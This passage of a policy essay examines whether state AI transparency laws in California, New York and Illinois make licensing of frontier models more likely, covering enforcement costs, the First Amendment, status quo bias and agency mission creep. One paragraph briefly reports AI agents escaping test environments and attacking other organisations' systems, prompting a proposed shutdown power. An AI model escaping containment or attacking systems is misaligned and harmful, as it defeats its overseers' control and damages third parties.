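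The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a space launch to 0.0001. *Certified Safe* says that it is hardly reasonable to expect a standard this precise for frontier AI, but that regulators may be able to manage without one.

According to its 2024 figures, the FAA's certification service employed more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, and the FDA had $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, $2.4 billion of it from industry fees. An AI regulator would need far less, because it would review only a few frontier models at a time, while the FDA oversees around 30,000 medical products. But it would compete with AI companies for staff, and only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government, compared with about 9% of all people with doctorates.

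Governments can also build testing capacity without a reporting law. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, without passing one, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the United States, Japan and Canada followed with their own institutes. If such an institute later made licensing affordable, a reporting law would have contributed little to that change.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, says that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for evaluating models before release. It estimates that setting these up would take months, if not years. New York's office could grow into the agency, which would save some of that time, but its current duties don't require it to produce the criteria or the standards.

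This suggests that a saving of 4 out of 12 is generous. If reporting saves only 1, licensing still costs 11, and the legislator who values it at 10 votes no. Only legislators who value licensing at between 11 and 12 change their votes.

### Hidden guns and known developers

A cheap gun register can save the police a lot of work, because gun owners are otherwise hard to find. Volokh writes that without a register, confiscating guns would mean searching every home, relying on informers or accepting that many people would ignore the law.

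Frontier developers are much easier to find. Carpenter and Ezell say that the companies behind the leading models are, for the moment, generally well known. Companies that sell access to their models have to advertise them. Even a developer that kept quiet would need so much computing power for a large training run that the company supplying it might notice. A list of large frontier developers is among the most complete information that reporting laws provide, but an official could compile most of it from news reports in an afternoon.

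Officials cannot easily see models that these companies have not released. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer might get one model approved and deploy another, or secretly copy a model after a supervised training run and use it internally. Detecting this would be a major expense for a licensing authority, and a reporting law could help. California, for example, requires summaries of internal-use risk and protects employees who report certain dangers. *Certified Safe* recommends whistleblower protection as a defence against this kind of evasion.

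These duties are closer to a gun register than the list of developers is, but they are still a weak version of one, because a company can summarise its risk assessments without listing every model it has. A company willing to run an unlicensed model in secret would presumably omit it from the summary too, so the state would still depend on an employee coming forward.

### If developers multiply

The comparison with guns would be closer if there were many more developers. *Certified Safe* projected in 2024 that the cost of training a model with the capabilities then expected from 10^26 operations would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028, and to less than $100,000 before 2030.

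This fall has two causes, which affect a licensing law differently. Cheaper computing power lets more developers reach a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from fewer operations and stay below it. *Certified Safe* estimates that computing performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years, which on its own would reduce $150 million only to about $38 million by 2028. Most of the projected fall would therefore come from better algorithms, which allow capable models that a fixed threshold misses.

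A legislature might respond by lowering the threshold, which could extend the duty to many small companies and research groups. Some of these release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Guha and colleagues noted that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already held more than 120,000 models, and that even a small proportion of them could overwhelm a registration system. Officials would not already know who all these developers were, so they would learn something new from a register.

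But more developers would mean more applications to review. Suppose it costs $5,000 to find a small developer and $500,000 to review its model. With 1,000 developers, a complete register would save $5 million, but the reviews would still cost $500 million, so the register would cut the total by about 1%. It would save a larger share if reviews were cheap and automated, though licences granted that way would give the public less assurance.

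The existing registers would not produce even this saving, because New York and Illinois require only large developers to file. A legislature would have to extend the duty to smaller developers, who would then have to comply. Some would be abroad, and others might design their models to stay outside the law. Guha and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, which responded to American limits on exporting powerful chips by designing slower ones that fell below the limits.

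### Filed documents as legal triggers

Volokh also describes a legal route to lower enforcement costs, in which an entry in the gun register helps the police get a search warrant. The documents that AI developers publish and file could similarly help authorities use their existing legal powers.

California and Illinois deliberately allow penalties for large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. Other laws may also apply, such as the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. If a company announced that it tested whether every model could help someone make biological weapons but did not do so, the Commission could argue that it had deceived its customers. Someone injured by a model might also cite a transparency report in a negligence case to show that the company knew of the danger. The New York and Illinois laws do not give private parties a right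 to sue, but that need not prevent such a case.

These triggers make it cheaper to punish or sue a developer, which moves the law towards binding standards rather than licensing. But they could still lead to something like licensing through a settlement. To end the case, a company accused of ignoring its framework might agree to let officials approve its next few models before release. It would then need permission to release those models even though no legislature had voted for licensing. The settlement would bind only that company, but others might start consulting the same officials to avoid similar cases.

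A gun register removes a constitutional obstacle to searching homes. An AI licensing authority would face no such obstacle to getting documents, because the statute could require every applicant to submit them. Reports filed under the earlier reporting duty would therefore help the authority mainly with companies that had not applied for a license.

Legal exposure also gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to enforce than precise ones, and California lets companies weaken their frameworks later. If frameworks become vaguer, they will be worse evidence in court and less useful to anyone drafting a licensing standard.

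### The prior-restraint objection

Reporting duties do not remove a constitutional objection to American licensing proposals. Because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that forbid speech or publication before it happens. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that makes developers wait for a licence may be a prior restraint.

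A dispute over encryption software comes closest to testing this. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption programs, and it counted posting the source code online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own program, sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the case left no binding precedent.

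The argument may be weaker for AI models. The panel relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads the billions of numbers in a trained model that way. A court might also distinguish publishing a model's weights from training the model in a data centre, because publishing looks more like speech. The objection is therefore probably strongest for open-weight releases.

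Even if a court accepted licensing in principle, it might insist on expensive safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove that the Constitution did not protect it. Under a similar rule, an AI licensing authority would have to decide quickly and defend each refusal before a judge. This would add to the cost of staff, testing and appeals, which are among the things that reporting laws do least to provide.

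Reporting laws raise the separate First Amendment question of whether the state may compel a company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with a social media company that objected to parts of a California law requiring reports on content moderation. If the AI reporting laws survive a similar challenge, the courts will have decided that the state can require a developer to publish information, but not whether it can forbid the developer to publish a model until an official agrees. Incident reports might give the state better evidence that a restraint was necessary, but the state would still have to meet the same legal test.

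A legislator deciding whether to support licensing must consider the chance that the courts will strike it down. In the original example, reporting had reduced the remaining cost to 8, and licensing was worth 10. If the state spends the 8 before the courts rule, and gets nothing for it if they strike the law down, the legislator should vote for licensing only if they think it has more than an 80% chance of surviving. The First Amendment does not bind the European Union, so European legislators can ignore the risk of a First Amendment challenge.

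## Changed baselines

A reporting law might make licensing easier to adopt even if it saves the state no money. People tend to judge a proposal by how far it departs from existing law, which is the baseline. "Shifting the baseline" can mean three things. Licensing may look like a smaller step once developers have to report. A moderate rule may look more reasonable because somebody has proposed a stricter one. Legislators in one state may copy another state's law and add to it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and not all of them imply that licensing becomes more likely.

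### Small steps

Volokh calls the habit of letting minor changes pass "small change tolerance". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, a blog version of part of his article, he explains it mainly by lack of time. Voters and legislators prefer to focus on a few big proposals, and reporters prefer a new story to the sixth or seventh step in an old one. People who haven't studied a small proposal may follow institutions they trust. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, he adds that opponents may keep quiet for fear of looking rigid, and he calls the whole mechanism "a plausible phenomenon, but far from a certain one".

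Suppose a group that dislikes regulation campaigns only against changes that add more than 3 units to its burden. If reporting, registration, audits, binding standards and licensing each add 2 units, a legislature could introduce all five in turn without a campaign, although the group would have opposed a single jump of 10. This works only if the steps are roughly equal. If the first four add 1 unit each and licensing adds 6, because developers would then have to wait for official approval, the group still campaigns against licensing. The earlier laws have reduced the last step from 10 units to 6, but it would have to fall to 3 to avoid a campaign.

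People are also unlikely to be apathetic about frontier AI. Volokh concedes that on a hot issue, several small steps may attract more attention in total than one large one. The few companies affected are rich and can pay people to read bills. Many people noticed when Illinois added its audit requirement. Within weeks, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) said the state was pushing the bounds of American frontier AI regulation, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) pointed out that no other American jurisdiction had such a rule.

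People are more likely to be apathetic about details, such as how often a company must renew a filing. The detail that matters most for licensing is whether officials can reject a registration. A sponsor in New York or Illinois could propose letting them reject companies that had broken their own safety frameworks, which would amount to licensing. Volokh describes how such a "loophole-closing" amendment can win over people who dislike seeing a law evaded, as well as people who don't much care. This is probably the best case for small change tolerance in AI, but the affected companies would have strong reasons to fight the amendment.

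Several institutions that busy legislators might follow describe reporting as a beginning. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. That reason counts against detailed rules, so it gives little support to licensing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others, calls SB 53 a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The next tasks it sets for California are better evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to AI that automates AI research. It also says that many governments will want to be confident in a model's safety testing before they allow its release, which is closer to requiring permission. A legislator who deferred to both reports would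 support more disclosure and testing, but neither report presents a licence as the next small step.

### Attachment to the existing law

Experiments give better support to a bias against change. In 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave nearly 500 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw a neutral list of options. Others saw the same list with one option described as the current arrangement, for instance because the money was already in a particular company's shares. Students chose an option more often when it was the current arrangement, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser called status quo bias. Applying their results to an election, they calculated that an incumbent would beat an otherwise evenly matched challenger by 59% to 41%. In 2021, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the scenarios online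 with about 600 Americans and found the bias in most of the scenarios.

The bias can lead similar people to prefer opposite options. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) surveyed two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of the customers with reliable service ranked their own combination of service and price first, and only 6% preferred the less reliable service at a 30% discount. Among those with unreliable service, 58% ranked their own combination first, and 6% preferred the more reliable service at a 30% higher price.

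The same attachment would protect a reporting law from both repeal and replacement by licensing. Suppose a legislator values no law at 0, reporting at 6 and licensing at 10, but will vote for a change only if it gains more than 5. With no law in place, they vote for licensing, which gains 10. Once the reporting law exists, licensing gains only 4, so they vote against it. A colleague with the same threshold who values the reporting law at −3 would have voted against passing it, but will not vote to repeal it, because repeal gains only 3.

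The bias also affects the earlier example of 100 voters, who chose reporting over no law and then licensing over reporting, each time by 55 to 45. If five of the 55 licensing voters preferred to keep the existing law, the second vote would be a tie and licensing would fail. It would take ten such voters to stop the later repeal of licensing, which would otherwise pass by 60 to 40. So a mild attachment to existing law would prevent this slide, but a strong one could also keep licensing in place if it passed.

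These studies concern people choosing for themselves, and a legislator may have career reasons to propose something new. Some reluctance to change is also prudent, since changing a law costs money and may go wrong. But legislative procedure reinforces the attachment to existing law, because a new bill must pass committees, two chambers and the governor, while the existing law stays in force if nobody acts. Volokh suggests that a legislator mildly opposed to audits may not bother to resist them, but mild supporters may not bother to back them either. Indifference therefore usually leaves the law as it is, unless committed sponsors push for the change.

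### The middle option

In the best-known experiment on middle options, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) asked 106 people to choose between a Minolta camera priced at about $170 and a better one at about $240. Half chose each. Another 115 people could also choose an even better camera at about $470. In this group, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. If the third camera had drawn customers equally from the other two, those two would have remained equally popular.

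Simonson and Tversky attributed this compromise effect to extremeness aversion, a reluctance to choose the option at either end of a range. Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996) found something similar in law. People judging a homicide case were more likely to choose a verdict when it lay between a harsher and a more lenient one. In a meta-analysis, Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha (2016) found general support for the effect, but its size varied a good deal between studies.

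For AI laws, the effect depends on which options people are comparing. If the options are no law, reporting and licensing, reporting is the middle one. A licensing proposal then helps a reporting law pass but gains no support itself.

Once a reporting law is in force, legislators may stop considering having no law at all. Their options might then range from reporting to licensing, with audits in the middle. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the state laws with a draft federal bill, observes that policymakers increasingly treat independent verification as "a middle ground" between company self-assessment and direct government review. This is consistent with both the experiments and ordinary bargaining, in which each side gives up something it wants. Nobody has shown similar legislatures different sets of options, so the record is not enough to tell the two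 explanations apart.

Repeated compromises would not lead to licensing as long as licensing remained the strictest option. If audits became law, the next compromise would be binding standards, and licensing would still be the strictest option. It would become a middle option only if legislators were seriously considering something stricter, such as the ban on training the most powerful models that some campaigners want. If that proposal gained support, extremeness aversion could start to help licensing, but it would do so with or without a reporting law.

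### Copying the state laws

It is easier to show that a law served as a template than that attitudes changed, because anyone can compare the texts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California Governor Newsom described SB 53 in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms in all three state laws.

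The table compares the enacted California text in AGORA with the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act.

| Clause | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Copied | Copied |
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for large developers | Copied | Copied |
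| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten, without "in detail" |
| Report on each new model | Seven basic items, plus risk summaries from large developers | Copied | Copied, with machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing for a public list of developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
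| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Official advice on changing the law | Yearly, on three definitions | Yearly, on any part | Yearly, on any part |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | None | Yes | None |
| Power to refuse or delay a model | None | None | None |

All three laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident and make the same three exceptions to the definition of catastrophic risk, one of which is for information that people could easily find elsewhere. New York also copied several of California's legislative findings. It kept the finding on timely incident reports and the closing statement of intent, but left out the sentence between them in SB 53, where California's legislators said that additional legislation might be needed.

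Legislators removed provisions from the template as well as adding them, so each law is not simply a stricter version of the one before. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Illinois restored them, including an anonymous process for employees to report dangers internally. Davis Wright Tremaine counts that process as an improvement on California's law, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, California requires one too. Illinois did not copy New York's clause allowing officials to consider additional reporting requirements.

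Most of the additions require more information or require it sooner. The Illinois audit is different because an outsider checks what the company has written. The auditor checks it against the law's requirements and the company's own framework, but the state sets no separate safety standard that a model must meet. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because, on its face, the law does not let the state decide which models are good or bad.

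New York's registration clause, which Illinois copied, comes closest to requiring permission. A company's statement must contain all the information that officials require, so officials might claim that a statement was incomplete and that the company was therefore operating unlawfully. The company could then supply the missing facts, whereas an applicant refused a licence might have to change its model. Still, opponents of licensing have more reason to watch this clause than the longer and more prominent sections on safety frameworks.

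California, New York and Illinois all let companies comply with certain duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but only Illinois requires that rule to include independent audits at least as strict as its own. This condition looks like a ratchet. If other states copied it, a weaker federal law would not release companies from state audits unless Congress overrode the states. But the Illinois exemption is also more generous, because following the federal rule can satisfy the whole Illinois Act, whereas in California and New York it replaces only the duties on incident reports. The condition protects the audit requirement but would not help introduce a licence.

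Uniform laws may also discourage the next state from going much further. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, and according to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the template as the basis for one, calling the approach "reverse federalism". The template has no licensing clause, and a company that can use much the same documents in every state would lose that advantage if one state started to require permission. Audits spread more easily, because a company that has already paid for an Illinois audit could give the same report to officials elsewhere. CSIS lists similar frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and those states could adopt the audit clause at little extra cost to the largest developers.

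Members of Congress took up the same text in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it closely follows the state laws but leaves out the New York and Illinois filing requirement. It adds audits every six months, which would assess both whether a company had complied and whether its precautions were adequate. Attorneys general could seek an injunction, a court order that might bar a company from doing something. These provisions go beyond disclosure and towards binding standards. The draft also contains a licensing scheme, but for auditors rather than developers. Virginia had also considered licensing auditors, but its legislature settled for a study.

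### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's proposals for regulating frontier AI became milder before any became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

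In July, the committee described the new bill as narrower than its predecessor, with a "light-touch approach". In another analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Besides the cuts to audits and penalties, legislators removed a duty to publish the reasoning behind any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. They also replaced public reports on the risks of internal use with confidential summaries. But they broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the number of people a risk could kill or seriously injure from more than 100 in July to more than 50 in the final law.

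The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

This history rules out a simple ratchet, in which every proposal is at least as strict as the one before. It is weaker evidence on whether a reporting law leads to licensing, because SB 1047 never took effect and so never changed the legal baseline. SB 1047 may still have changed what people compared SB 53 with. A duty to publish documents looked moderate next to a bill that could have kept a model off the market, as the camera experiment would predict. But the governor's veto had also shown the sponsors what he would not sign, which alone could explain the milder bill.

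New York is a better test because its governor decided after California had enacted SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amendments addressed Governor Hochul's objections to the legislature's stricter bill by aligning the RAISE Act with California's law. Even the definition of a covered model now matches California's, whereas the legislature's version had applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider this convergence more important than the remaining differences.

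California's law thus gave Hochul a ready-made alternative to a stricter bill. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also reports pressure from the technology industry, so she might have weakened the bill anyway. She might also have vetoed it if she had no Californian text to borrow, in which case that text helped New York to get a law at all. A critic could add that sponsors accept weaker bills only until they have a first law, and then press for more. New York's final Act fits neither account neatly, since it requires less than the state's legislature had voted for and more than California does.

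## Agency mission creep

The routes described so far all depend on legislators changing their votes. The officials who run a reporting law might also move it towards licensing by stretching their existing powers and then obtaining more. This is mission creep, the growth of an agency's activity or powers beyond its original task. It requires an agency with room to grow, and the reporting laws differ widely in whether they create one.

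### Ball's argument

In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), the policy analyst Dean Ball described how such growth might happen. California was then considering SB 1047, and the version Ball read would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certifications from developers. He used the Division as his example, but his argument covered any agency that regulates AI models rather than how people use them.

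Ball made two assumptions. Over 10 to 20 years, AI will probably threaten the economic interests of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. Regulators also respond to pressure, both from these groups and from politicians who depend on them. He then told a story in roughly six steps:

1. The new agency has little to do. If a terrorist uses a model to attack a water plant, the FBI will take over the case. If nobody does, the staff file certifications that they have no power to approve.
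2. The staff want to prove their worth, for the sake of their own careers and of the agency, so they look for something to police.
3. AI starts to threaten a powerful group. In Ball's example, parents use it to teach their children at home, and public schools lose pupils and jobs. The models doing the teaching are probably the ones the agency already regulates.
4. Teachers' unions and legislators ask the agency whether these models are biased or follow the state curriculum. It has no authority over such questions, but its budget may be at risk if it seems unhelpful.
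5. Officials reread the certifications. Experts disagree about what counts as good safety practice, so it is easy to find fault. The officials write a stern letter, demand internal records or bring a lawsuit.
6. Grateful legislators give the agency more staff and wider powers.

The Division could also have widened its own reach. SB 1047 covered companies that used more than a set amount of computing power to fine-tune a covered model, meaning to train it further for some purpose. The Division could change that amount at will, and Ball saw nothing to stop it from choosing one low enough to cover almost any model used in education or law.

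Ball thought that such a regulator "almost guarantees" that many beneficial uses of AI will eventually be blocked or hindered. That is a strong claim for an argument with six steps. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have about a 12% chance of happening. Ball could reply that many professions will come into conflict with AI, and that the agency needs to give in only once. If there were ten independent conflicts, each with a 12% chance of the agency giving in, the chance of it giving in at least once would be about 71%. But the conflicts would not be independent, since an agency that resisted the teachers would be more likely to resist the lawyers too.

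His story also ends with an agency that interferes in how people use AI, which is not the same as licensing. An agency can cover more companies or more subjects without gaining the power to refuse a release. The fifth step comes closest to licensing. A company that has received one stern letter might create de facto licensing by showing officials its next certification and waiting for their answer before it releases a model.

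Ball later supported SB 53, which set up no such division. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he changed his position partly because the arrival of reasoning models made him expect faster progress. He still warned that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones. He has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, on which he advised.

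### The reply beneath the essay

A reader who shared Ball's worries left a comment defending a small amount of regulation. The reader argued that if an AI scandal broke out in California, an existing agency would bend its rules a little to be seen doing something. Without an agency, politicians would write a new law in a panic. The reader expected that law to be broader and worse, and thought its regulators would face the same bad incentives. If so, the chance of licensing without a reporting law (*q*) might be higher than the chance with one (*p*).

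The alarm of September 2026 is a partial test of whether a modest law keeps stricter proposals off the agenda. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom responded by ordering two agencies to recommend changes to state law, including outside evaluation of models and a "kill switch" for shutting them down, an idea from the bill he had vetoed in 2024. He did so even though SB 53, a modest law, had been in force for more than eight months.

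The November recommendations would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This would be a considerable power, but developers could still release a model without getting permission first.

This does not fit Ball's story well either. One of the two agencies was the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports under SB 53, so the officials running the reporting law did help propose new powers. But they did so because the governor told them to after a real scare, not because they were short of work. The idea of a kill switch also did not depend on a reporting law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had proposed a federal version in July, although Congress had passed no reporting law for frontier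 developers.

The reader's main claim, about the laws that legislatures eventually pass, remains untested. Testing it would require comparing states with and without a reporting law after the same scandal, but the states with such laws are also the ones most inclined to regulate.

### What officials want

Ball's second step assumes that officials want their agency to do more. The economist William Niskanen set out the standard version of this idea in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), arguing that officials try to maximise their agency's budget because their pay, power and reputation tend to rise with it. They can often succeed because legislators know what the agency's work is worth to them but not what it costs.

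Suppose a legislature values an agency's first investigation at 9, the second at 8, and so on down to 1 for the ninth, and each investigation costs 5. A well-informed legislature would pay for no more than five. But if the agency offers nine investigations for 45 or none at all, the legislature has no reason to refuse, because the nine are worth exactly 45 to it. The agency then does almost twice as much work as it should, and the legislature gets no net benefit.

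Studies of officials give this theory only limited support. André Blais and Stéphane Dion, who edited a collection of tests in 1991, found that agencies usually ask for larger budgets, but the evidence that officials profit personally was weaker. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap (1989) found that the growth of an American federal agency did little for its employees' pay. Julie Dolan (2002) found that senior federal executives wanted less spending than the general public did in most areas, even areas that their own departments managed. Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004) found that a substantial share of the heads of American state agencies surveyed between 1964 and 1998 did not want their agency to expand at all. Niskanen later narrowed his claim to the part of the budget that officials can spend as they like.

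The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often prefer autonomy to growth. He used "autonomy" to mean having a task that is clearly the agency's own, with few rivals and few outsiders telling it how to do the work. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that dealers would bribe his agents. Wilson's rules for protecting an agency include avoiding tasks far from its core work and tasks that create hostile constituencies. An office set up to receive reports would break both rules if it began licensing frontier models.

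Wilson relied mainly on case histories. Madalina Busuioc (2016) later compared how national authorities dealt with two European Union agencies. They were reluctant to cooperate with Europol, whose police work overlapped with their own, but more willing to work with the border agency Frontex, which helped them do theirs. This supports Wilson's view that agencies guard their territory, but guarding territory can also lead agencies to grow. New York now has an office to administer the RAISE Act, an enforcement unit under the Attorney General and, as CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) describes, a new research centre that will examine whether AI systems are safe. Each may try to claim a task before one of the others does.

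Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, emphasises an agency's reputation. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he compared three federal departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won new programmes because they had built a reputation for competence and had allies in many different groups. The Department of the Interior had neither advantage and won much less freedom. Carpenter's cases show agencies gaining powers that nobody had originally planned to give them, which is what Ball fears. But they gained these powers by doing their work well, not for the reason Ball gives, which is that an agency has too little to do.

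In a 2002 study of 450 drugs, Carpenter also found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finished its reviews sooner when the disease a drug treated had received more media coverage, or when a richer organisation represented its patients. This supports Ball's assumption that regulators listen to organised groups, but the pressure in this case was for faster approval. AI companies and the businesses that use their models are at least as well organised as the teachers in Ball's example, and would press an AI agency to leave them alone.

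Concern for their reputation could make officials either want or avoid the power to refuse a model. The public will blame them if they approve a model that then causes a disaster, a risk they avoid if their office only files reports. But if a warning turns up in the office's files after a disaster, people will ask why it did nothing, and the officials will have a strong reason to seek the power to stop a release. On this view, an agency is more likely to seek a veto after a visible failure than during the quiet years that Ball describes.

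### Which agencies have room to grow

Four features of a law would make Ball's story more likely. The first is a dedicated agency. The story's first two steps need one, because officials with plenty of other work don't need AI to justify their jobs. Discretion over thresholds would let the agency cover more companies without a new statute, and rule-making power would let it demand more from each of them. A budget tied to its activity would give it a financial reason to do more.

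The table scores four regimes, giving 1 point for each feature that is present and ½ for each that is partly present. It scores SB 1047 as written in the version that Ball criticised.

| Feature | SB 1047's Frontier Model Division | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated body | Yes (1) | No; Cal OES and the Attorney General share the work (0) | Yes, within the Department of Financial Services (1) | Yes, within the European Commission (1) |
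| Discretion over thresholds | Yes, for fine-tuned models (1) | No; officials can only advise (0) | No; officials can only advise (0) | Yes; the Commission can amend them and designate individual models (1) |
| Rule-making power | Partly; guidance and technical definitions (½) | Almost none (0) | Yes, for reporting and publication (1) | Partly; detailed rules for applying the Act (½) |
| Budget that depends on activity | Partly; fees on certifications, up to its costs (½) | No (0) | Partly; developers pay whatever the office costs (½) | No; it comes from the EU budget (0) |
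| Total out of 4 | 3 | 0 | 2½ | 2½ |

Equal weights are arbitrary, and a high score shows only that an agency has room to grow. Still, the gap between California and the others is large enough that it would remain under most changes to the weights.

Legislators removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 in August 2024, shortly before passing the bill, and replaced it with a Board of Frontier Models. The bill already applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, and legislators added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning one. Officials could not lower either figure without a new law. The version Newsom vetoed would therefore have scored lower than the version Ball criticized.

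California's reporting law gives officials very little basis for expanding their role. Cal OES's work includes earthquakes, homeland security and disaster grants, and a California State Senate budget paper puts its proposed resources for 2026–27 at $3 billion and 1,914 posts. AI reports can be only a tiny part of that work, although the agency has recruited at least one of the researchers who wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53. Cal OES receives incident reports but cannot sue, so the officials who might find fault with the paperwork in Ball's fifth step could not punish the company themselves. That power lies with the Attorney General, whose office does not receive the reports.

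An earlier draft of SB 53 gave more of this work to the Attorney General's department, which would have reviewed incident reports and enforced the law. A California Legislature analysis of that draft estimated the ongoing cost at about $2 million a year for eight positions and outside consultants. The money would have come from the state's General Fund, so the department would have had to compete with schools and prisons for any increase.

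Conditions in New York are much more conducive to mission creep because the state has a new, dedicated office that can write rules, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that its first full-time appointment, in September 2026, was its deputy director, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and will start to enforce the Act in January 2027, so it has no record yet from which to judge how it will behave.

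The New York State Senate text requires large developers to pay all of DIGIT's direct and indirect costs, with no upper limit. Expanding the office would therefore cost taxpayers nothing, which removes one of the usual reasons to refuse. But the legislature still has to authorise the spending, and the companies that pay are few, rich and likely to complain.

DIGIT's rule-making power could lead to de facto licensing. The Act lets the office consider further requirements, including that developers send it their safety frameworks. Officials could ask for each new framework a few weeks before a release, and companies might start to wait for their comments even if no rule required it. Making the wait compulsory would be harder, because the Act lets a developer publish its transparency report on the same day it releases the model.

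The Attorney General's new enforcement team may fit Ball's description even better than DIGIT does. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the team, announced on 17 November, was still hiring. It will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and develop policy proposals. Only a handful of companies are large enough to face the Act's main penalties, and if they all comply, the team will have more time for proposals. However, it will also enforce other AI safety laws and help investigators elsewhere in the department, which may take up that time.

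The EU AI Office scores as high as DIGIT, but for different reasons. The Commission can change the computing threshold that marks a model as posing systemic risk, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, though many of them work on research and industrial policy. Companies pay the Office no fees, so it cannot raise money by taking on more work.

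The Commission already has powers that no American state has given its officials. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But European legislators granted these powers openly in the AI Act, and the Commission has also sought more through legislation. In the proposal that led to the July 2026 amendments, it asked for its AI Office to supervise AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. This would not require anyone to obtain the Office's approval before releasing a model.

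### Redirection from above

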